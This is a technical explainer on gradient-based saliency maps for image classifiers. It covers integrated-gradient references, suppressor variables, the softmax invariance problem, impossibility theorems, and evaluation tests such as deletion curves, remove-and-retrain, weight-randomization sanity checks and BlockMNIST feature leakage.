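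Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference with a score near zero and no visible content, such as a black image. They warn that a low score alone isn't enough. Someone could alter a picture of a microscope almost invisibly until its "elephant" score is zero, but using that picture as the reference would produce a map full of artefacts. Noise would also qualify as a reference, though black may give cleaner pictures of edges. Other researchers average over many references, usually drawn from the training data, an approach that *FRInGe* (2026) describes as more stable in practice. Averaging makes the result depend less on any one image, but researchers still have to choose the set. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that authors should report them with the map.

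### Bright pixels that carry no signal

Saturation makes pixels dark that ought to get credit. The opposite also happens, and a pixel can be bright without containing any information about what the feature detects. Let $s$ be a signal and $d$ be noise that is independent of it. One pixel records both, $x_1 = s + d$, and another records only the noise, $x_2 = d$. The ideal feature is

$$x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s.$$

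The model's gradient is $(1, -1)$, so both pixels score 1 in the map. But the second pixel alone contains no information about $s$. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor because the model uses it to suppress noise in another input.

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, used this example to warn brain researchers, who often read a classifier's weights as a map of the relevant activity. The noise could be a heartbeat picked up by two sensors, only one of which also records the brain response. Looking only at the largest weights doesn't avoid the problem. In their second example, the first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the class and the second has 0.04. The best linear classifier combines them to reach 0.92, and gives the uninformative second channel twice the weight of the first.

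Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) write in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that lighting and weather could act as suppressors in photographs. For instance, a network that judges a bird's colour might correct for the evening light by subtracting some of the colour of a nearby wall. The wall would be bright in the map, and a viewer might conclude that the network had learned to associate birds with walls.

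Integrated gradients has the same problem. For a linear feature, its score is the weight times the difference between the pixel and its reference value, so the suppressor scores zero only if the two are equal. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) proved that gradients, integrated gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP all assign importance to the suppressor in a two-input classification problem with correlated Gaussian noise. (LIME fits a simple model around one example, and SHAP averages over many combinations of inputs.) Even a test that removes an input and measures the loss in accuracy counts the suppressor as important, because the model is less accurate without it.

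All of this depends on Wilming and colleagues' premise that an input is important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer, and one can reject that premise. By their standard, scoring the second pixel is an error. But the feature does depend on that pixel, since brightening it by 0.1 while leaving the other alone lowers the feature by 0.1, and the gradient measures this correctly. The gradient supports the claim that the feature depends on this pixel, but not the separate claim that the pixel holds the evidence.

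The latter needs information about the data. For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose scoring each input by its covariance with the model's output. This is also what Hilton's method gives for a linear feature, so it too can highlight pixels that the feature ignores. Add a third pixel, $x_3 = s + e$, with noise $e$ of its own, that the feature doesn't use, and let the signal have a variance of 1:

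| Pixel | Contents | Absolute gradient | Covariance with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal and noise | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Noise only | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Signal and other noise, unused | 0 | 1 |

Only the first pixel is bright in both columns. Wilming and colleagues found that the methods that assign zero to the suppressor all use the correlations in the data. Their proof covers a linear model with two inputs, and they say that importance still needs a clear definition for more complex, non-linear cases. Covariance can also miss evidence in those cases, such as a pixel that is either very dark or very bright when the object is present.

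The two claims also lead to different predictions about interventions. Editing the second pixel in the image file changes the feature. Changing the noise at its source, by altering the light or the heartbeat, changes both pixels equally and leaves the feature at $s$. Haufe and colleagues use a near-identical example to question what it means for a model to "use" an input. In the bird example, the map would make the network look vulnerable to changes in the light, when it has learned to cancel them out.

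Correlated pixels also make it unsafe to draw conclusions about the task from one network's map. If two pixels always have the same value, a network that uses only the first is exactly as accurate as one that uses only the second, but their maps are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of correlated inputs can be both faithful to the model and stable. Training the same network again could therefore reverse the order of two pixels without either map being wrong.

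### Freedom in the class scores

A classifier usually ends with a softmax, which turns the class scores $f_1, \dots, f_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score multiplies the softmax numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels. The probabilities stay the same on every image, but the gradient of each class score changes from $\nabla f_i$ to $\nabla f_i + \nabla g$. Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the map of a class score can look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* and list their own FullGrad among the methods it affects.

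For example, let the score for "dog" be $3x_1$ and the score for "cat" be $x_1$. The dog map is $(3, 0)$. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both scores changes it to $(3, 5)$, so the second pixel is now brighter, although it has no effect on either probability. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier. After such a change, Grad-CAM heatmaps made from the class scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture instead of the football, while those made from the probabilities didn't change.

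The argument does not apply to a target that depends only on differences between class scores, because $g$ then cancels. Such targets include a probability, its logarithm, the usual training loss, and one class score minus another. In the example, the dog score minus the cat score has the gradient $(2, 0)$ before and after the change. The argument also does not apply to networks that output a single number without a softmax.

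This problem doesn't affect the map of an internal feature either, because adding $g$ to the class scores doesn't change the feature's activation. The map correctly shows which pixels drive the feature. It can't show whether the feature affects the decision, because later layers may cancel the feature, just as the softmax cancels $g$.

Probabilities bring back the problem of saturation. The gradient of $\log p_i$ is

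$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j,$$

which is close to zero when the network is nearly certain of class $i$. Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can then dominate the map. They also show that tiny ripples, like those SmoothGrad tries to average out, can distort the gradient of the loss. The difference between two class scores doesn't fade as the network becomes more certain, so it is often the safer target, although it explains only why the network preferred one class to another.

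Class-score maps often resemble the object, even though they can look like anything. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a class score also acts as a rough model of what images of that class look like, and the gradient reflects this model. They tested the idea on an 18-layer ResNet by training one version to make the implicit image model more realistic and another to make it less realistic. The first version produced cleaner maps and the second produced noisier ones. Surprisingly, when they replaced the pixels that a map ranked lowest, the first version's maps identified unimportant pixels in the ordinary network better than that network's own gradients did. This supports their hypothesis, and it is a reason not to take a clean, object-shaped map as proof that the map describes the decision of the network it came from.

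### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a result about every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its value (or average value) at the reference. It is linear, in their definition, if a pixel's score depends only on that pixel's own function whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each pixel. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

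The theorem is about using a pixel's score to predict how the output would behave if that pixel varied within some range around its present value, such as whether brightening it would raise or lower the output. No rule for making this prediction has a better guarantee than random guessing, provided two assumptions hold. The reference must lie at least partly outside the range, and the set of possible models must include simple piecewise linear functions, which ReLU networks can represent.

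A single pixel is enough to see why. Let the reference be 0 and the pixel's value be 1, and compare two functions:

$$f_A(x) = x, \qquad f_B(x) = \begin{cases} 1.5x & \text{for } x \le 0.8 \\ 2 - x & \text{for } x > 0.8. \end{cases}$$

Both $f_A$ and $f_B$ are 0 at the reference and 1 at the actual value. Any method that satisfies completeness must therefore give the pixel a score of 1 in both cases, even though brightening it raises $f_A$ and lowers $f_B$. With many pixels, the proof uses linearity to reduce the problem to one pixel at a time.

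The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient is +1 for $f_A$ and −1 for $f_B$, so its sign distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always be used to determine whether the output responds to a pixel when the changes are small enough, while complete and linear methods can fail even then. How small the changes must be depends on the network. An absolute-gradient map can also show whether the output responds, but not in which direction, so it too gives the same value, 1, for both functions.

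The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's description of it as a conflict between reasonable requirements that no attribution method can escape. It is also a worst-case result, so attribution might work better on trained networks than on the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on networks trained on three image datasets: MNIST, clothing pictures and CIFAR-10. They varied single pixels by up to 10% of their range in either direction, then tested whether the attribution scores predicted the direction and size of the effect. Integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did little better than guessing, although the last three sometimes did much better on datasets with only a few inputs, such as credit applications. The gradient is evidently unreliable for changes of this size, even though the theorem doesn't cover it.

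The paper's alternative is to change the pixel and run the network again. Suppose the output can never change faster than the pixel does, and the question is whether varying the pixel by up to 0.05 can move the output by 0.01. By the paper's formula, five random trials detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises steeply when pixels vary together, and the paper estimates roughly 20,000 for ten pixels. A gradient map takes much less computation, so it makes sense to use one to choose which pixels to test.

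### What an absolute gradient does guarantee

For any image where the feature $f$ has a gradient $g$, a small change $e$ to the pixels gives

$$f(x + e) = f(x) + g \cdot e + r(e),$$

where the remainder $r(e)$ becomes negligible compared with the size of $e$ as the change shrinks. In a ReLU network the remainder is exactly zero until some unit switches on or off. In the three-pixel network, with its original image, the third pixel has a gradient of −6 and can rise by about 0.13 before the second unit switches off. For a rise of 0.3 the gradient predicts a fall of 1.8, but the feature falls by only 0.8.

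If only pixel $j$ changes, by a small amount $t$, the size of the effect is approximately $|g_j|\,|t|$. A pixel twice as bright in the map therefore has twice the effect for the same change. If every pixel may change by up to $t$, the largest effect is approximately $t \sum_j |g_j|$, which occurs when every pixel moves in the direction that raises the feature, or every pixel moves in the direction that lowers it. The map $(4, 1, 6)$ adds up to 11, so changes of 0.01 can raise the feature by at most 0.11, from 1.6 to 1.71. To reach this maximum, the first two pixels must become brighter and the third darker, but the map leaves out the signs that show these directions.

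Over a dataset, $t$ times a pixel's mean absolute gradient is approximately the average size of the change in the feature when only that pixel changes by $t$, provided $t$ is small enough for every image in the sample. A score of zero means that the pixel had no first-order effect on the feature in any image in the sample, but a larger change to the pixel could still have switched the feature on.

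## Tests that remove pixels or scramble the network

An absolute gradient describes only the effect of small changes to an image, but people reading a map usually want to know whether the bright pixels mattered to the model's answer. The most direct check is to remove those pixels and run the network again.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest score in the map to the lowest.
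2. Replace the top-ranked few with a neutral fill, such as black or the dataset's average colour.
3. Run the network and record the probability of the original class.
4. Replace the next few pixels and run it again, until the whole image is gone.
5. Plot the probability against the fraction of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

In a deletion test, a small area under the curve is good because it means the probability fell early. An insertion test starts from the blank image and restores the top-ranked pixels first, so a large area is good. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses 100 steps and the average colour of the training images. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a single score. For an internal feature, both tests measure the feature's activation instead of the probability.

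The three-pixel network from the first section shows what the test rewards. With zero as the fill, its feature changes like this:

| Order of removal | Start | One pixel removed | Two removed | All removed | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By absolute gradient (3, 1, 2) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.13 |
| By gradient times input (1, 2, 3) | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Average over all orders | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.93 |

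The absolute gradient does worse than a random order, although its scores measure sensitivity exactly. The third pixel has the largest absolute gradient, but its gradient is negative, so removing the pixel raises the feature. The deletion test measures each pixel's contribution relative to the fill, so a correct sensitivity map can score poorly on it.

The result also depends on the fill, the way of masking and the step size, which together determine the images the network sees during the test (*Beyond Output Faithfulness*, 2025). A high insertion score shows that the restored pixels were enough to produce the answer on those images, but not that the network reached it through the same internal computation as on the full photograph. In experiments on models that outline objects, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion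 tended to favour broader maps and ranked the methods differently from deletion.

Some recent methods skip gradients and search directly for regions with high scores. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) try many combinations of image regions and keep those that best preserve the model's answer. In one example this raised the insertion area from 0.772 to 0.889. Such a search shows which regions are enough for the model to keep its answer under that kind of masking. But it more or less optimises the insertion score, so that score is no longer an independent check.

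### Remove and retrain

A photograph with half its pixels blanked is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the predicted probability may fall because the image is strange rather than because important pixels are missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet picture with the average colour, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks of the same design, trained on pictures with the same damage, reached 63.53%, which shows that most of the information was still there but the original network couldn't use it.

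Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), therefore trains new networks. They made a map for every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trained ResNet-50 from scratch five times on each modified dataset. They tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Food 101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). If a ranking is good, removing its top pixels should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels or those ranked highest by a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector that doesn't use the network.

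| Ranking used to remove 90% of pixels | Accuracy on Birdsnap (%) | Accuracy on Food 101 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel filter | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Gradient | 56.08 | 78.36 |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02 | 83.14 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 9.23 | 15.69 |

Gradients did worse than random removal. On ImageNet, too, accuracy was higher after removing pixels by gradient (66.75%) than after removing them at random (63.53%). The gradients in the table keep their signs, so the pixels with the most positive gradients are removed first and those with the most negative gradients are removed last. Even so, people often cite this result as evidence against gradient maps in general.

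Another of Hooker and colleagues' experiments suggests that this matters a great deal. They also trained networks on only the top-ranked pixels. On Food 101, the top 10% by gradient gave an accuracy of 78.82%, the bottom 10% gave 78.36%, and a random 10% gave about 68%. Both ends of the signed ranking were therefore more informative than a random sample, and removing the top 90% left one of those ends in place. (DiffROAR, a later version of the test, compares the two ends of a ranking directly.)

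Squaring the gradients ranks large positive and large negative values highest. Taking the absolute value gives the same ranking, so results for squared gradients also apply to absolute-gradient maps. With squaring, Hooker and colleagues found gradients slightly better than random removal. That is much better than the result in the table, but still weak support for gradient maps.

Squaring made a far larger difference to SmoothGrad than to a single gradient, which it helped only a little, so squaring alone can't account for the result. With ordinary SmoothGrad, removing 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points on either dataset. Squaring each of the 15 noisy gradients before averaging them brought accuracy down to 12.40% and 8.34%. Hooker and colleagues did not explain why, but noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while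 the other methods removed pixels scattered across the picture.

### A different model, and a preference for blur

The retrained network isn't the one that produced the maps. Hooker and colleagues accept this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. The inference is weaker when accuracy doesn't drop. If the original network uses only one of two identical pixels, removing that pixel doesn't lower accuracy, because the retrained network learns to use the other. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as indicating which features matter in the dataset more than what one particular model does.

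Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has this ambiguity. They generated data with 16 inputs, of which only four contained the signal, and removed the other 12 first. Accuracy fell quickly if they didn't retrain the model, but held until all 12 were gone if they did. They took this as proof that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 inputs shared a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 as suppressors to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model did depend on the 12, so the early drop in accuracy came partly from removing inputs it used.

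Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue to the class. For example, if the removed pixels exactly cover a bird, the network can still use the bird's outline.

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) found that slightly blurring finished maps before the test improved the mean ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three removal rates. This is a problem for the test because blurring uses only the map, so it can't add information about the network. Blurring also improved the mean result in 78 of 81 comparisons for ROAD, a variant designed to reduce the leak through the mask's shape.

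This is probably because nearby pixels contain much the same information, so a network can fill in scattered gaps but not a large hole. Song and colleagues tested this on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs. With half of each image missing, accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered at random and 28.15% when they formed one randomly placed rectangle. With 90% missing, accuracy was 61.95% and 5.33%, respectively. Across methods, mask smoothness accounted for 82–95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal rate.

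This makes the success of SmoothGrad-Squared much harder to interpret. A random rectangle has no connection to any network, yet it did about as much damage as the best maps in the 2018 study, although on a different set of birds. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR score level with those of the two leading methods. In the same experiment, accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not fall for integrated gradients until 70% of the pixels were gone.

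Researchers still disagree about how far to trust ROAR. Sarpong and Commey consider it one of the more defensible tests because it controls for unfamiliar images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses it to support a new method and reports that accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 30% with half the pixels removed. Given Song and colleagues' results, such a comparison needs blurred versions of the rival maps as a control. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) proposes variants that need less computation because they only fine-tune the network, including one that adjusts just the final classification layers with 10% of the training data. Fine-tuning keeps the tested network closer to the original but doesn't by itself remove the bias toward blurred maps.

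### Scrambling the network

Another kind of test changes the network instead of the image. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random numbers in 17 stages, working from the output layer back towards the input. After each stage they made a new map and compared it with the original. One of their measures was rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

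The plain gradient map and Grad-CAM both changed. Guided backpropagation, a modified gradient that also discards negative values at each ReLU on the way back, hardly changed. In a separate example with a network that estimates a child's age from a hand X-ray, guided backpropagation produced practically indistinguishable maps for the trained network and a completely random one.

For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the rank correlation between signed maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The correlation between absolute-value maps stayed much higher, and the bird in the test photograph remained visible in them after several stages of scrambling. Both methods multiply by the input, which is the same before and after scrambling. For example, suppose an image is $(1, 0, 0.2)$ and its gradient is $(3, -2, 1)$ before scrambling and $(-2, 4, 1.5)$ after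 it. Gradient times input gives $(3, 0, 0.2)$ and then $(-2, 0, 0.3)$. The absolute values rank the pixels identically, a correlation of 1, while the signed values have a rank correlation of −0.5. Much of the visible shape in an absolute-value map can therefore come from the photograph.

Plain gradients don't contain this factor, but they can still trace outlines in an untrained network. Adebayo and colleagues show why with one 3 × 3 filter followed by a ReLU and a sum. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the filter weights at the surrounding positions where the ReLU is on. In an even patch of sky, the ReLU is in the same state everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern of on and off positions changes, which changes the gradient. This happens even with random weights, so a map may outline a dog neatly because of the network's architecture.

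They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise the training images. The gradient maps again differed substantially from those of networks trained on the correct labels. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive scores across most of a handwritten digit.

Failing these tests is a serious problem for anyone who wants to debug a model, but passing them is weak evidence because a map of fresh random noise would pass perfectly. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirmed that methods with unmodified gradients respond to scrambling, but suggested that scrambling also makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Part of the change in a map could come from this extra noise.

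The order of scrambling also affects the result. Starting at the output leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. The network still detects the same edges and textures, so a map that reflects them would be expected to stay similar. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary check, citing published criticism of this top-down order. In its test on VGG16, scrambling the last three layers gave plain gradients similarity scores between 0.19 and 0.42, while a method the paper calls SplitLRP stayed at about 0.99 or above. According to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025), later versions of the test scramble from the bottom up or average the maps over noisy copies of the image.

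Whether a map passes a scrambling test can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) completely scrambled a medical image classifier and compared its built-in maps before and after. Their cosine similarity was 0.963, which suggests that the maps fail the test, but the brightest 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values, because both consist largely of the same even background. Absolute-gradient maps have no negative values either, so a rank correlation or the overlap of the brightest pixels is a safer measure for them.

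### Comparing methods at the same layer

Researchers also score maps by how well they match an object's outline or a box around it. This measures agreement with the person who drew the outline, so it can penalise a correct map. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map is bright on the water and scores badly, while a misleading map that is bright on the boat scores well. Even when an accurate map scores well, the score doesn't show which part of the outlined area the network used. To recognise a dog, for example, the network may have relied on the collar, which lies inside the dog's outline.

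In 2022, Rao, Böhle and Schiele tried to avoid this problem by using grids in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arranged four photographs, usually of different classes, in a 2 × 2 square. The network had classified each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence. For each class, they measured the share of the map's positive scores that fell on the photograph of that class. A map with evenly spread scores gets 25%.

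At the pixel level, gradient methods did poorly on VGG11 and ResNet-18, with positive scores nearly as likely to fall outside the right photograph as inside it. Grad-CAM did much better, but it normally explains only the last few layers, which is an easier task. When Rao and colleagues applied integrated gradients and gradient times input at that same final layer, the two methods performed about as well as Grad-CAM. When they applied Grad-CAM to early layers, it did badly. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the choice of layer.

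Even in a grid, it may be unclear which pixels affect a class score. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the features of the dog in the lower right influenced the class score of the dog in the upper left, so a map of that score that highlighted both dogs could be correct. Rao and colleagues therefore built a version in which each class score was connected to only one photograph. Gradient methods were then nearly perfect, because the derivative with respect to a disconnected pixel is zero. Grad-CAM failed when two photographs showed the same class. Because it averages gradients over positions, it highlighted both, although only one could affect the score. This test shows that gradients give no credit to pixels with no path to the target, but it doesn't test how they distribute credit among connected pixels.

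Smoothing also helped here. On VGG11, pixel-level integrated gradients blurred with a 257-pixel-wide kernel on 448-pixel images localised better than Grad-CAM at the final layer. Blurring signed contributions lets neighbouring positive and negative scores cancel, leaving each area's net contribution. Blurring absolute gradients can't do this because their signs have been removed.

### Do larger models give better maps?

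Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, found that larger models do not consistently produce maps that better match the relevant region of an image. They tested 11 ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers, with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters, using five methods that included plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. The images were photographs of pets and two sets of chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), all with outlines of the relevant region.

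The main measure, relevance rank accuracy, is the share of top-ranked pixels that fall inside the outlined region, counting only as many pixels as the region contains. A second measure averages the share of positive scores inside the region and the share of negative scores outside it. Of 90 statistical comparisons between model sizes, 42 showed a significant difference, and the largest model in a family scored highest in only 11. Most of the differences were negligible or small.

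The scores themselves are low enough to change what this result means. A random ranking scores, on average, the fraction of the image that the region covers:

| Dataset | Expected score of a random ranking | Plain gradients, lowest to highest of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.320–0.367 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.247–0.296 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.014–0.033 |

Gradient maps did somewhat better than chance on the COVID-19 images and only slightly better than chance on the pet images. On the second measure, where random signed scores give 0.5, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method all scored between 0.495 and 0.504. Because the maps did so little better than chance, the study is good evidence that using a larger model doesn't fix them, but weak evidence about whether larger models rely more on the right regions.

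The maps did depend on what the networks had learned. When Cedro and Chlebus scrambled ten random layers of a pretrained ResNet-50, the new gradient maps had almost no correlation with the old ones. So a map can pass a scrambling test easily and still be close to chance at finding the object.

On the pneumothorax images, the models separated healthy from diseased lungs reasonably well (0.77 to 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but the maps barely overlapped the outlined areas. Cedro and Chlebus suggest that the models may have relied on other cues in the X-rays. But noisy maps would overlap just as little even if every model used the collapsed lung, so the overlap can't distinguish the two explanations.

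## Experiments in which the informative pixels are known

Researchers can tell a noisy map from an accurate map of an unexpected cue by building the images themselves. They put a signal that determines the label in certain pixels, fill the rest with patterns unrelated to the label, and train a network until it classifies new images accurately. The network must then use at least some of the signal pixels, so a map of its class score should be brightest there.

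### Comparing the top of a ranking with the bottom

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested an assumption behind most uses of absolute-gradient maps: that pixels with larger gradients are more relevant to the prediction than pixels with smaller ones. They began with ordinary datasets and a variant of remove-and-retrain that they call DiffROAR. For a fraction $k$, they made one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top-ranked $k$ of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom-ranked $k$, with everything else set to zero. They trained a new network on each copy and compared the two:

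$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k).$$

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful to the new network than those with large ones.

The results depended on the dataset. For small fully connected networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the score was positive at every $k$ below 100%. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it was about zero for most values of $k$. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%.

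Shah and colleagues also tested "robust" networks, which are trained adversarially. Adversarial training alters each training image, within a small limit, to raise the network's error as much as possible, and trains the network on the altered images. The robust networks did much better on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10 with $k = 20\%$, the scores were roughly −5, 2 and 1 percentage points for three other standard architectures, and about 15 points for their robust versions.

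Scatter in the maps could explain part of this gap, because the pixels next to scattered top-ranked ones can replace them and bring the score close to zero. Scatter alone wouldn't explain the negative scores. DiffROAR also assumes that the retrained networks use the same information as the original, an assumption that Shah and colleagues call its major limitation.

### BlockMNIST

To avoid relying on retrained networks, Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which is the label. The null block contains a square crossed by diagonal lines, regardless of the label.

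Standard and robust networks both classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking the whole null block almost never changed the predicted class. Yet the standard networks' gradient maps were bright on both the digit and the null block, while the robust networks' maps were bright only on the digit.

Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient on one image also marks places where the signal appears in other images. They call this feature leakage. They tested it with a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. The null block looked the same as before, but now it stayed dark in the maps of standard networks too. Networks trained on this version scored only about 55% when the digit was at the bottom, compared with 50% for guessing. They had hardly learned to respond to digits there, so we should expect small gradients in that area.

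### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of the task. In its simplest form, an image is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, the other nine are zero, and the label is the sign of the non-zero number. They showed that, for a very wide network with one hidden layer, some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a gradient of the same size at all five places where the signal can appear, and of zero at the other five. Trained networks with 10,000 hidden units showed the same pattern.

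On these images, the classifier in the proof amounts to adding up the first five numbers:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5.$$

If the signal is in the second place, the first five numbers are $(0, 1, 0, 0, 0)$ and their gradient is $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$. The four 1s at the other places are correct sensitivities, because raising any of those numbers would raise the score. They are misleading only if the gradient is used to find which part of this image produced the answer. The average gradient over the dataset is also $(1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, which is correct because the network uses all five places across the dataset.

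The sum is easy to attack. If every number can change by up to 0.35, the image can become $(-0.35, 0.65, -0.35, -0.35, -0.35)$, which adds up to −0.75, and the classifier gives the wrong label. Shah and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training leads instead to a classifier with a threshold at each place. Up to a constant factor, it is

$$g(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\text{ReLU}(3x_i - 1) - \text{ReLU}(-3x_i - 1)\big].$$

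A number between −1/3 and 1/3 has no effect on $g$. On the original image, the gradient is therefore $(0, 3, 0, 0, 0)$, which marks only the signal. On the attacked image, the signal contributes 0.95 and each of the other four numbers subtracts 0.05, so the total is 0.75 and the label is correct. Shah and colleagues could not prove that adversarial training produces this classifier, but the gradients of the robust networks they trained on this task marked only the signal.

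In this small example, gradient times input would also remove the leak, because the unused places hold zeros. But the null block in BlockMNIST isn't empty, and integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, occlusion and one other method all marked it in standard networks. Occlusion doesn't use gradients. It covers one small patch at a time and records how the score changes, so its result suggests that the null block has some effect on the score, even though it almost never changes the predicted class.

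Later papers disagree about what leakage is. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) treats it as a fault in the model and edits the model to reduce it. That is reasonable if the network should ignore the null block entirely, but Shah and colleagues' blanking test suggests there were few wrong answers to fix. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reports leakage in integrated gradients maps of both standard and adversarially trained networks, so adversarial training may not always remove it.

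### Planted shapes and the average gradient outer product

BlockMNIST shows that a single image's gradient can include information about the rest of the dataset. Katakam tried to make use of such information by combining the gradient with the diagonal of the average gradient outer product, $G$. The proposed map, AGOP-Weighted, multiplies each pixel's absolute gradient by a weight between 0 and 1:

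$$W_j = \left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\right| \sqrt{\frac{G_{jj}}{\max_i G_{ii}}}.$$

Here $f$ is the score of the predicted class, and $G$ is an average over correctly classified training images. If a pixel's gradient is usually small, the weight reduces its attribution even when its gradient on this image is large. Katakam also tested the diagonal of $G$ alone, which gives the same map for every image (AGOP-Global).

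The planted tasks come from Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*. A network has to classify noisy images that contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four blocks, in the form of a T or an L:

- **Linear:** the shape brightens its pixels. The T is always near one corner and the L near the opposite one.
- **Multiplicative:** the positions are the same, but the shape scales the background noise instead of adding to it.
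- **Moving:** the shape brightens its pixels, at a random position and rotation.
- **XOR:** every image contains both shapes, each either added or subtracted, and the class depends on whether their signs match.

Katakam used 8 × 8 images, in which a shape covers four pixels, and a network with 234 parameters. A further test used CLEVR-XAI, which contains rendered scenes of metal and rubber objects, and a ResNet-18 that predicted which material was more common with 91.5% accuracy. The scores below measure the overlap between a map's bright area and the correct pixels, calculated as the number of pixels in both divided by the number in either.

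| Method | Linear | Multiplicative | Moving | CLEVR-XAI | Milliseconds per CLEVR-XAI image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random map | 0.059 | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.130 | 0.07 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.201 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.124 | 11 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.218 | 0.048 | 0.540 | 0.109 | 132 |
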